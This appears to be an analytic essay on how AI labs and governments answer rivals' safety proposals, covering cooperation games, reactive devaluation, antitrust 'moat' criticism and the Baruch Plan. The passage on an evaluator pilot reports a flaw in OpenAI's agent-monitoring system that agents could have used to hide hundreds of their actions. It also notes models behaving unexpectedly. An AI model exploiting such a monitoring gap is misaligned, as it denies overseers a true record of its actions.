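# How AI companies and governments respond to their rivals' safety proposals

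## What a safety proposal is and what a reply to it can do

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete with one another, and so do the governments behind them. A safety proposal is an offer by one of these rivals to accept a limit, a test, an inspection or an exchange of information to reduce a shared danger, usually if others do the same. The rival that makes the offer is the proposer, and the rival that answers it is the responder. Answers range from full acceptance to flat refusal, but most fall in between, where a responder can sound friendly without making clear what it has committed to.

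An exchange in September 2026 shows the difficulty. On the 12th, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, called on his competitors to slow down and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, replied the same day. According to The Indian Express, he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. By the next morning, Berkowitz (2026) had reported in *AI's most powerful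 CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Altman promised that OpenAI would copy one of the three steps, but he named no evaluators and no date, and he accepted no limit on the speed of development. Even that one step had no fixed content at either company, so a promise to do "the same" could mean several things. OpenAI announced its first evaluators in November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported researchers' complaints that the outsiders had narrow assignments, could not read the company's internal messages and, in one team's case, had to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff whom it had not approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. That answer has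 some merit. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic, too, had acknowledged that rules for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remained unsettled. The first evaluator Anthropic named, Accenture, was already a business partner.

How a reply should be classified therefore depends on what the proposer asked for and whom they asked. Amodei's essay contains at least three proposals addressed to different parties: one that any company can carry out alone, one that needs the other companies and some legal help from Washington, and one for governments. Someone who replies with a single sentence of agreement may be accepting all of them or only the least demanding one.

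### The possible replies

The replies below stand in order of how much they bind the responder on the day it gives them.

1. Accept. The responder takes on the whole measure on the terms offered. A small example of a measure that both sides carried out in full dates from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and made the results public, as OpenAI reported that August. Neither company had to hold anything back to do it.
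2. Match in part. Matching means answering a rival's step by taking the same or a comparable step. A partial match covers some of what the proposer asked and leaves the rest, as Altman's pledge did.
3. Accept on conditions. The responder makes a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if named others act, or that lapses if they do not. A company might agree to delay its next large training run provided that its two nearest competitors delay theirs.
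4. Counterpropose. The responder offers a different measure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called Amodei's direction correct and pointed to his own plan for an industry standards body; Elon Musk, who runs xAI, reshared an interview in which he had urged competitors to review one another's models before release, as Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, recounted.
5. Engage without committing. The responder joins talks or welcomes the idea and accepts no obligation. Musk's first public answer to the essay, "Dario is right", is about as short as noncommittal engagement can get. It becomes stalling only when the party does not want agreement and gains from the delay.
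6. Refuse. The responder declines the measure, or declines to discuss it.

The order reflects only how much each reply obliges the responder to do now. A conditional promise to accept a strict limit could do far more good than the unconditional adoption of a trivial test, if the condition is ever met. A reply at the bottom of the list can also be justified. *When Not to Negotiate*, an article in the University of Colorado's law review, defends a presumption in favour of negotiating but holds that good reasons can rebut it. It also warns that parties commonly exaggerate the drawbacks of talking and underestimate the benefits, so it is worth examining the reasons for a refusal before calling it prudent or obstructive.

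Responders also mix these replies. Altman had matched Amodei's first step, but the day after his pledge he began to describe a different way to take the second. He wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or for the exemption from competition law that Amodei wanted.

The list leaves out ambiguity and blame shifting because either can accompany any item on it. Ambiguity is strategic when a speaker deliberately leaves wording open to more than one reading and gains from doing so. "We will do the same" is open to more than one reading, but Altman may not have intended this, since he wrote within hours of the essay, before anyone had drawn up detailed terms. Blame shifting means acting or speaking so that an audience holds another party responsible for the failure to agree. A refusal can shift blame ("they never meant it"), and so can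 an acceptance with a condition the other side is certain not to meet.

### Why replies are strategic

With the safety measures in dispute, each side may gain if all hold back and lose if it holds back alone. Nobody would need to propose a measure to a rival if it were good for each party whatever the others did. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual name for this situation, the prisoner's dilemma.

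The prisoner's dilemma is a precise claim about preferences, however, and other claims also fit that description. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The tables use illustrative numbers, with A's listed first and higher numbers representing better outcomes.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

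Assurance game:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The tables differ only in whether a company would rather race while its rival holds back or have both hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would rather race. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. If nobody can check what it does, a company with these preferences does best by agreeing to a proposal for mutual restraint and continuing to race.

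In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will really hold back. Restraint then brings A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. A can therefore have good reason to agree sincerely if it expects B to do the same, but doubt about each other can stop two companies from getting a slowdown they both want. The worse it is for A to restrain while B races, the more confident A must be that B will hold back. If that outcome is worth −2 to A instead of 1, A must be more than 80 per cent sure.

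Which table describes the AI companies depends on how each weighs the danger against the gains from winning. Someone who believes, as Amodei wrote, that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could within 6–12 months be capable of taking over the entire internet has reason to prefer a shared slowdown to winning a reckless race, which makes the situation an assurance game. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or who looks mainly at the commercial stakes, will see a prisoner's dilemma. A third kind of party prefers the race even to mutual restraint and will not agree however the proposal is worded, though it may still find talks useful. All three can send the same friendly reply, so a responder has to guess its rival's preferences.

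The model also simplifies drastically by having only two players, who choose once. There are more than two frontier companies, and Axios reported a fear among American laboratories and policymakers that a slowdown by the United States alone would hand the lead to China. Even if A and B trusted each other perfectly, a third competitor could keep racing. But real rivals meet again and can respond to each other's conduct, which can make restraint the better choice even under the preferences in the first table. Suppose that each holds back for as long as it sees the other hold back, and let *q* be the chance that B catches A cheating early enough to resume racing itself. A gets 3 if it holds back. If it cheats, it gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 2*q*, so cheating is the worse choice once *q* exceeds one half. Under these preferences, restraint depends on the chance of detection,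 which a warmer tone in the reply does not raise.

### The other audiences

A reply to a rival is rarely addressed to the rival alone. The public, allies, commercial partners, legislators, investors and the responder's own staff also hear it, and they do not all want the same thing. Investors had a special reason to listen in September 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* asked how a market eager for profits would respond to deceleration. Employees had signed the call for the means to slow down. Legislators can impose on everyone what one company offers, or grant the legal permission that company says it needs. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, a long-standing partner of OpenAI, backed independent auditors and in the same post insisted that a handful of entities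 must not control the frontier.

Mayer (2009), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, observes that when nations negotiate, the toughest bargaining often takes place within them, because an agreement that benefits the country as a whole still hurts some factions. He wrote about states, but a company with a safety team, a sales force and shareholders is similar. A vague reply to a rival's proposal may therefore reflect an unresolved internal dispute and have little to do with the rival.

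In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), the American strategist Fred Iklé defined negotiation as a process in which parties put forward explicit proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement". Jeong's *International Negotiation* quotes this definition as a classic. Iklé included the word "ostensibly" because parties also negotiate for what he called side effects, which are gains other than an agreement, such as time, information or a better image. A government can learn a lot about a rival's programme by asking detailed questions about a proposal that it never intends to accept. A company can get favourable headlines by endorsing a slowdown before it has worked out a single obligation.

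Proposers also get side benefits from their proposals. Days before Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had suggested that AI laboratories were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. But side benefits prove little about motive, because a sincere party gets good headlines too. Suspicion becomes reasonable when a party keeps taking the side benefits but passes up every chance to reach an agreement.

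### Talk, signals and checks

Cheap talk consists of statements that don't bind the speaker or directly affect the speaker's payoff. In both tables, a company that means to race is still better off if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to announce its own restraint, and the rival learns little from the announcement alone. However, *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) presents a model of crisis bargaining in which states that dispute two issues at once can change each other's beliefs a great deal through cheap talk. The model concerns threats and resolve, so it applies only loosely to offers of restraint, but it is a reason not to dismiss every unsupported statement as noise.

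A costly signal is an act whose consequences are worse for an insincere party than for a sincere one, and bad enough to deter the insincere party from imitating it. Admitting outside evaluators who may publish their findings meets this definition, at least in theory. A company that breaks its safety promises risks being exposed, whereas one that keeps them risks only some embarrassment and perhaps some trade secrets.

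The same evaluators can also verify that a party is keeping its commitments to others, which is why Amodei called them the key step. Verification is difficult. In a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, which suggests that a company may not fully know whether it is keeping its own commitments. OpenAI said that it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not confirmed the repairs, and they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive material. Companies legitimately worry that evaluators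 might carry secrets to competitors. But any restriction that protects secrets could also conceal a broken commitment, and a company with something to hide will find restricted access much easier to offer than full access.

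## Distrust of a proposal because a rival made it

A company or government usually has to judge a rival's proposal before anyone can verify much, and one of the few facts it has from the start is who made the proposal. A company that rejects a competitor's testing scheme, but would have welcomed the same scheme from a university, may be making a mistake. But it may also be reasoning well, because the competitor had many possible schemes to choose from and may have picked this one for its own advantage.

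Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it, whether or not the lower rating is justified. The rating is biased if it drops further than the evidence about the adversary's motives justifies. Psychologists have demonstrated the drop in several settings, but have found it much harder to establish how much of it is bias.

### The experiments

In the best-known experiment, from the 1980s, Stillinger, Epelbaum, Keltner and Ross asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The researchers told some that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, some that it came from unnamed policy analysts and others that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Of those told it was Reagan's, 90 per cent thought it would favour the United States or treat both sides evenly, compared with 80 per cent for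 the analysts and 44 per cent for Gorbachev. These figures include people who thought the plan even-handed, although writers often shorten them to "per cent favourable".

The version attributed to the analysts is a neutral baseline. Compared with it, support was 10 percentage points higher when the plan was attributed to Reagan and 36 points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev. Even if only 30 people had heard each version, chance would be a poor explanation for the 36-point gap, though it could easily explain the 10-point one. The survey is therefore better evidence that Americans penalized a plan for coming from an adversary than that they favored one for coming from their own president.

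Ross (1995) brought this and other early experiments together in a book chapter, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*. The original paper was still under review at a psychology journal when Ross listed it among the references of an earlier article, and later authors generally cite it as an unpublished manuscript.

Another early experiment took place at Stanford, where students were demanding that the university sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromise plans and varied which one the university was supposedly about to adopt. Students tended to think less of a plan when they were told the university was about to adopt it. Both plans came from the same adversary, so dislike of the source cannot explain the difference.

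Later work examined a conflict in which the respondents had far more at stake. In one of three studies reported in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews read a real peace plan that Israelis had written. They rated it less favourably when they believed it was Palestinian than when they believed it came from their own government.

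The next study used a Palestinian plan, and both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs devalued it when they thought the other side had written it. The researchers also attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was then dovish (inclined to compromise). Arabs and Jewish hawks, who favoured a harder line, thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks could therefore see their own government as an adversary. A company's sales staff might likewise distrust a proposal from its safety team.

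The remaining study examined whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently once they know who wrote it. For example, if a company promises outside evaluators "regular access", a reader who trusts the company might imagine weekly visits, while one who distrusts it might imagine a tour once a year. Their ratings of the proposal would then differ partly because they understood its terms differently.

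Even a concession by one's own side can become less appealing when the opponent likes it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Maoz gave Israeli Jews a news report about a concession Israel had offered. They viewed the offer more favorably after reading that the Palestinians had rejected it than after reading that they had accepted it. A proposer may therefore wonder what it has given away when a rival accepts quickly.

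Distrust also affects how people interpret a rival's actions. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) reported two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which tested whether costly signals reassure sceptics. Doves, who needed reassurance least, became more trusting and hawks moved less, so the signals pushed the two groups further apart.

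Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found a similar imbalance between good and bad news. Americans in his experiment took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This can be rational, since wrongly trusting an enemy can do more harm than wrongly suspecting one. Still, a state would have to do much more to improve its reputation than to damage it.

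The Israeli studies are conceptual replications of the American work, meaning that they test the same idea with different people and proposals. They do not repeat the survey about Reagan and Gorbachev, whose Cold War audience can no longer be recreated. The expected effect clearly failed to appear among Jewish doves, which suggests that it depends on how people already regard a proposal's author. All these results come from ordinary respondents who had little chance to investigate the proposals. Political elites and the public have generally reacted similarly in such experiments, but a government or an AI company can also have engineers and lawyers study a proposal for a month.

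### When the author's name is evidence

*Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements*, a 2010 article on Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, points out that the belief "what is good for them is bad for us" is not necessarily irrational. Someone unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably learn something from who supports it. How much they can learn depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict.

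Suppose A and B could make 100 deals. Thirty would help both, thirty only A, thirty only B, and ten neither. A deal drawn at random helps B 60 per cent of the time. If A proposes every deal that helps it and no others, it proposes 60 deals, of which 30 also help B. A deal that A proposes therefore helps B only 50 per cent of the time, so B has good reason to think slightly less of a deal because A proposed it.

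The other rows of the table change the mix of deals and keep the same assumption.

| Helps both | Helps only A | Helps only B | Helps neither | Chance that a random deal helps B | Chance that A's proposal helps B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 90% |

When 5 deals help both sides and 45 help only A, B should expect nine out of ten of A's proposals to be bad for it. If the numbers are reversed, A's support is a good sign for B, because almost any deal that helps A also helps B. Two companies that share a danger and compete for customers may find that most proposals help them both when they discuss how to stop a model from escaping its controls, but that most help only the proposer when they discuss who may sell it.

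The assumption about what A proposes also matters. If A expects B to recognise a one-sided deal, A may not propose it. Suppose that in the first row A drops 20 of the 30 deals that help only itself. Of the 40 deals it still proposes, 30 (75 per cent) help B, which is a higher share than among random deals. A might also propose a deal it does not want because it expects B to refuse and hopes to gain from the refusal.

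These percentages apply only while B can't tell which of the 100 deals it has been offered. If B can work out the effects for itself, it learns nothing more about them from knowing who wrote the deal. Suspicion of a rival's motives is therefore a much better reason to examine the terms more closely, especially the parts that only the rival understands, than to stop reading. The need for implementation, as *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* calls it, is also an argument for welcoming a rival's enthusiasm. An agreement does little good unless both sides carry it out, and a rival is more likely to carry out one that it likes.

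This makes the experiments harder to interpret. Pedestrians could not work out which missiles a treaty would eliminate or how inspectors would count them, so they sensibly considered that Gorbachev wanted it. To prove that people discounted his plan too much, the researchers would have needed an independent estimate of how often such plans were bad for the United States.

A responder can also reason correctly from a mistaken view of its rival. One common mistake, which psychologists call naive cynicism, is to expect other people to be more self-serving than they are. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married people how much responsibility they bore for good and bad events in their marriage, and how much their spouses would claim. People expected their spouses to take too much credit and too little blame, but the spouses tended to claim too much of both. A company that overestimates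 a rival's selfishness in this way will judge that too many of the possible deals help only the rival, and so will discount the rival's proposal too heavily.

### Dulles and Soviet concessions

The political scientist Ole Holsti described a more persistent kind of distrust in *The Belief System and National Images* (1962). He coded what John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, said publicly about the Soviet Union's hostility, strength, success and general character. Dulles saw more Soviet hostility at some times than at others, but his low opinion of Soviet character hardly changed. When he saw less hostility, he tended to attribute it to Soviet weakness or failure.

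In 1956, for example, Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the decision to economic need and suggested that the men might go to work on more dangerous weapons. A Soviet leader would have struggled to reassure him, because he treated keeping troops as a sign of hostility and cutting them as a sign of a labour shortage.

Dulles may have been partly right about the motive, since the Soviet economy did need workers. But his reasoning can't be right in general, because someone who counts both an act and its opposite as evidence of hostility can't learn from what a rival does. If a refusal to cut the army would have made Dulles more confident that the Soviet government was hostile, the cut should have made him at least slightly less confident. A weak rival's concession can also be worth having, because a government that can no longer afford a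 large army may sincerely want an agreement that lets it keep a small one.

Holsti's evidence is limited because Dulles was speaking in public, to Congress and to allies he wanted to keep united, and had reason to sound less impressed by Soviet gestures than he was. A chief executive who scoffs at a competitor's safety plan may likewise be speaking to customers, and may think better of the plan than the remarks suggest.

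### The charge that safety proposals protect the leaders

Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law, questioned the motives of companies that ask Washington for new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law at the same time. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that they wanted barriers to entry that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

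He had reason to think that leading AI companies could gain a lot from rules that slow down newcomers. In August, he had called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and said that building a competitive model seemed to be getting cheaper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Others in Washington shared his suspicion, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A "moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out.

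Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the charge at greater length in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He accused a few dominant companies of using fear to win permission to form a cartel. He compared outside evaluators with credit-rating agencies. In 1975, American regulators gave three agencies official status without publishing criteria by which others could earn it. The agencies took fees from the companies whose securities they rated, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cited Europe's carmakers, who won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that modern cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and service.

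The comparison with the rating agencies is a good reason to worry about evaluators whom a company chooses and pays. It is a weaker argument against outside evaluation itself, because the agencies failed by being too lenient with the companies they rated. Stricter and more independent evaluators would have been better.

Gomez has interests of his own, so anyone who discounts Amodei's proposal because of Amodei's interests has the same reason to discount Gomez's criticism. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own premises, and it pitches them to governments and businesses that don't want to depend on Silicon Valley, so a warning about a Silicon Valley cartel also helps promote its products. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) described a surge of inquiries after a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two of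 its models offline in June. Cohere had also agreed to a merger that valued the combined company at about 20 billion dollars.

Gomez's concession is more informative because it did not help his case. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute was over who writes them, when he could have dismissed the danger as a marketing story. Two days later, he said that the risks were real and that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

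Altman, Musk and Hassabis's support for Amodei is weak evidence against the charge. They compete with one another, but each runs a leading laboratory, and a measure that protected leading laboratories as a group would appeal to all of them. Evidence from outside that group is more useful. Sharma attributed the change of mood partly to incidents in which existing models behaved unexpectedly in real computing environments. He also reported that Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that the companies might be unable to control the systems they were racing to build.

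The best reply to Gomez and Ferguson begins by conceding that Amodei's plan may serve Anthropic. Companies rarely propose measures that harm them, so rejecting every proposal that benefits its author would exclude almost all proposals, including those that help everyone. The author's motive is evidence about a measure's effects, but it does not determine whether the measure reduces danger. DuPont was the world's largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer when it supported international limits on them in 1986, and critics have long pointed out that it stood to gain from selling substitutes. Governments agreed on limits the following year and later tightened them, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

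Critics can take the danger seriously without accepting the terms that the leading companies wrote. Suppose a score measures how capable a model is, and the leading company's model scores 100 while a smaller rival's scores 80. If an agreement limited every company to raising its score by 10 per cent in a year, the leader could reach 110 and the rival only 88, so the gap would grow from 20 points to 22. If the agreement instead capped every score at 110 for that year, the rival would be free to catch up. The most advanced model could reach the same level under both agreements, but only the first protects the leader, so a critic who cares about the danger can ask for the second.

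Compliance costs raise a similar problem, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. An outside evaluation programme that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% at a company with revenue of $500 million. A rule that applied only to models above a certain capability level would spare many small companies that expense without relaxing the requirements for the most dangerous systems. It would not help a small company that wanted to build such a system.

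Some parts of Amodei's plan also deserve more suspicion than others. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators binds only Anthropic and doesn't disadvantage its competitors. A joint limit on the speed of development restricts competition by design. It would also come at a time when, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observed, Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to establish market dominance before selling shares to the public. The plan's strict limits on AI chip exports would also hold back foreign rivals, giving Beijing a similar reason for distrust.

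The request for an antitrust exemption is the part of the proposal most open to suspicion, because the companies may not need one. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations, whereas Law360 described requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to The Indian Express, antitrust experts replied that existing doctrine allows companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety and had been working together for several weeks.

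Talking about safety is legally easier than agreeing to hold back products, which is close to what competition law exists to prevent. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Cautious lawyers could want an antitrust waiver for such an agreement even if their clients had no wish to shut out competitors. A waiver that covered only named safety measures, expired after a fixed period and let smaller companies take part would satisfy those lawyers and give the leading companies much less room to protect themselves from competition.

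## Proposals and counterproposals made to be refused

A proposer that is sure its rival will refuse can safely offer a deal it does not want. The proposer keeps its weapons or its lead, and the rival has to explain why it turned down a plan for peace or safety. Proposers usually secure the refusal with a joker clause, a term they include because they expect the other side to reject it.

In *The Diplomacy of Disarmament* (1960), the political scientist Joseph Nogee reviewed fourteen years of talks between the Soviet Union and the Western powers. He wrote that every plan combined widely popular proposals with at least one feature that the other side could not possibly accept. When the other side rejected the plan, the proposer could claim that its rival opposed disarmament altogether. Nogee and John Spanier later wrote a book about such tactics, *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962). According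 to The Harvard Crimson's *Disarmament Prospects*, Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, pointed out that each side would submit an extremely complex proposal that it knew the other would find unacceptable, and would gain time to develop weapons while the talks dragged on.

"Every plan" is too strong, because after a negotiation fails, anyone can call the clause that caused the failure a joker, whether or not it was written to be refused. Nogee himself acknowledged that some of these clauses may have been bargaining points and others may have been left over from unsettled disputes within the proposing government.

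A term can also be hard to accept because the proposer needs it. Suppose an AI company offers to delay its next model if a competitor does the same, and insists that inspectors may enter the competitor's data centres at short notice. The competitor may hate the idea, but without inspections the first company could not tell whether the competitor was secretly training a model. The same wording could also be a joker, a term meant to be refused, depending on what the first company would do if the competitor said yes. The inspections are a demanding term if the company would then delay its model, and a joker if it would start looking for a way out.

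An offer made to be refused is risky for the proposer. Suppose that it gains 1 if the rival refuses but loses 4 if the rival accepts, because it must then either carry out a deal it dislikes or back out in public. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average gain is (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below one in five. The proposer therefore wants a term that the rival is almost certain to refuse. It also has no use for a substitute that would be easier to accept, whereas a proposer that needs inspections should be interested in any other method that would catch cheating equally well. Nogee noticed that negotiators who dropped one such term, or "joker", often brought in another, so the two sides seemed to be settling their differences but never reached an agreement.

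### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with uranium, and license and inspect the rest (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once this system was working and governments had agreed on punishments for violators.

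Baruch added that no country should be able to veto a punishment. The Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members of the Security Council, could veto the Council's decisions, and it did not want to give up any of that power. Baruch argued that there would be little time for debate, because he estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

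Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a draft convention that would ban atomic weapons. It would also require countries to destroy them all within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). His proposal largely reversed the order of steps in Baruch's plan.

| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
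| What happens first | The authority takes control of uranium and dangerous plants everywhere | All countries ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks |
| What happens later | The United States gives up its bombs | Countries settle how to check compliance |
| Who is exposed in between | The Soviet Union, which has stopped its own programme while the Americans still have bombs | The United States, which has no bombs and cannot tell whether the Soviet Union is building any |

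Neither government would go first. On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's veto clause, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the *New York Herald Tribune* article reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan could do little to control the Soviet atomic industry without Soviet agreement, and OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

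The veto clause was arguably a joker. It did not appear in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the State Department study on which Baruch based his plan. Nogee argued that the plan could have worked without it, because the UN Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves, alone or together, against a violator. Other delegates saw the problem at once. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that they received Baruch warmly in public but called the clause "unrealistic" in private. The United States never offered to drop it. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that by the time Baruch had finished revising the plan, its hedges had begun to look like deliberate pitfalls.

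But a government about to give up all its atomic weapons had reason to care about punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. The introduction to a later study for Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, describes the plan as an early and serious attempt at control. Nogee left open the possibility that Baruch meant to trade away the veto clause if Moscow accepted everything else. He also doubted that Congress would have approved the plan even if Moscow had. Baruch may therefore have been sincere in proposing a deal that his own country would not have carried out.

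Documents from Stalin's papers suggest that dropping the veto clause would not have saved the plan. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* introduces them by saying that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, watched the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. In November 1946, after seeing how the Americans had reacted to a Soviet proposal for arms reductions, Molotov suggested adding an international control body, to be set up through the Security Council. He was willing to improve the proposal's appearance, but the Soviet Union was rushing to build a bomb at the same time.

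Gromyko's convention was a one-sided offer, one that the proposer would like the other side to accept but doesn't expect it to. Moscow would have been delighted if Washington had accepted, because the Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy and could have continued its research in secret. Nogee considered the lack of workable controls the convention's joker, but a joker is a different sort of trick, because accepting it can embarrass the proposer.

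The Baruch Plan would have looked like a trap to Soviet leaders even if it had been wholly sincere. They expected capitalist countries to vote together on any control board, and *Pravda* argued that nobody could find "independent people" to run one. To them, the plan meant handing their uranium to an organisation in which their opponents would have most of the votes. Their refusal therefore revealed very little about whether Baruch was sincere.

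### The Soviet offer of May 1955

By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and had shifted towards disarmament in stages. Britain and France had proposed a staged plan in June 1954. The Soviet Union rejected it at first but accepted it on 30 September as a basis for a treaty, according to an American chronology kept by ICAAD.

On 10 May 1955, Moscow went much further, and Nogee lists several terms it took from the West. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would each cut their armed forces to between 1 million and 1.5 million men, and Britain and France to 650,000 each, figures close to those the Western powers had proposed in 1952. Countries would ban the use of nuclear weapons after making three quarters of the conventional cuts and eliminate the weapons once the cuts were complete, as Britain and France had suggested. Moscow also wanted an early end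 to nuclear tests, and it publicly admitted for the first time that no known inspection system could find a hidden stock of nuclear weapons.

The same plan required every country with military bases on another country's territory to close them. Nogee read this as a demand to dissolve NATO and SEATO, the American-led alliances in Europe and South-East Asia, and treated it as the joker, the clause that the other side could not accept.

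Within days, James Wadsworth, the American delegate, said he was gratified to find so many Western ideas in the Soviet plan. In July, Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders in Geneva and shifted attention to a scheme for inspecting each other's territory from the air. On 6 September, Stassen placed a reservation on every disarmament position the United States had taken before Geneva, saying that advances in weapons might have made much of the earlier discussion of inspection out of date. The United States no longer stood by its old proposals, though it had not formally withdrawn them. When Soviet negotiators again pressed for a limit of 1 million to 1.5 million men in 1956, the United States rejected it and proposed 2.5 million for each superpower.

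In a 1990 *World Politics* article, Matthew Evangelista argued that the Soviet offer had been serious and that much of the resistance to an agreement lay in Washington. Soviet behaviour that year partly supports him. Five days after making the offer, Moscow signed a treaty to withdraw its troops from Austria. In September it agreed to give up its naval base at Porkkala in Finland, so the offer's clause about foreign bases had some substance. It also announced large cuts in its army in 1955 and 1956 without waiting for anyone to match them. Washington had reasons to avoid some of the terms. In June 1955, according to ICAAD, Eisenhower approved the conclusion that a moratorium on testing hydrogen bombs would not serve American interests except as part of a comprehensive agreement with safeguards.

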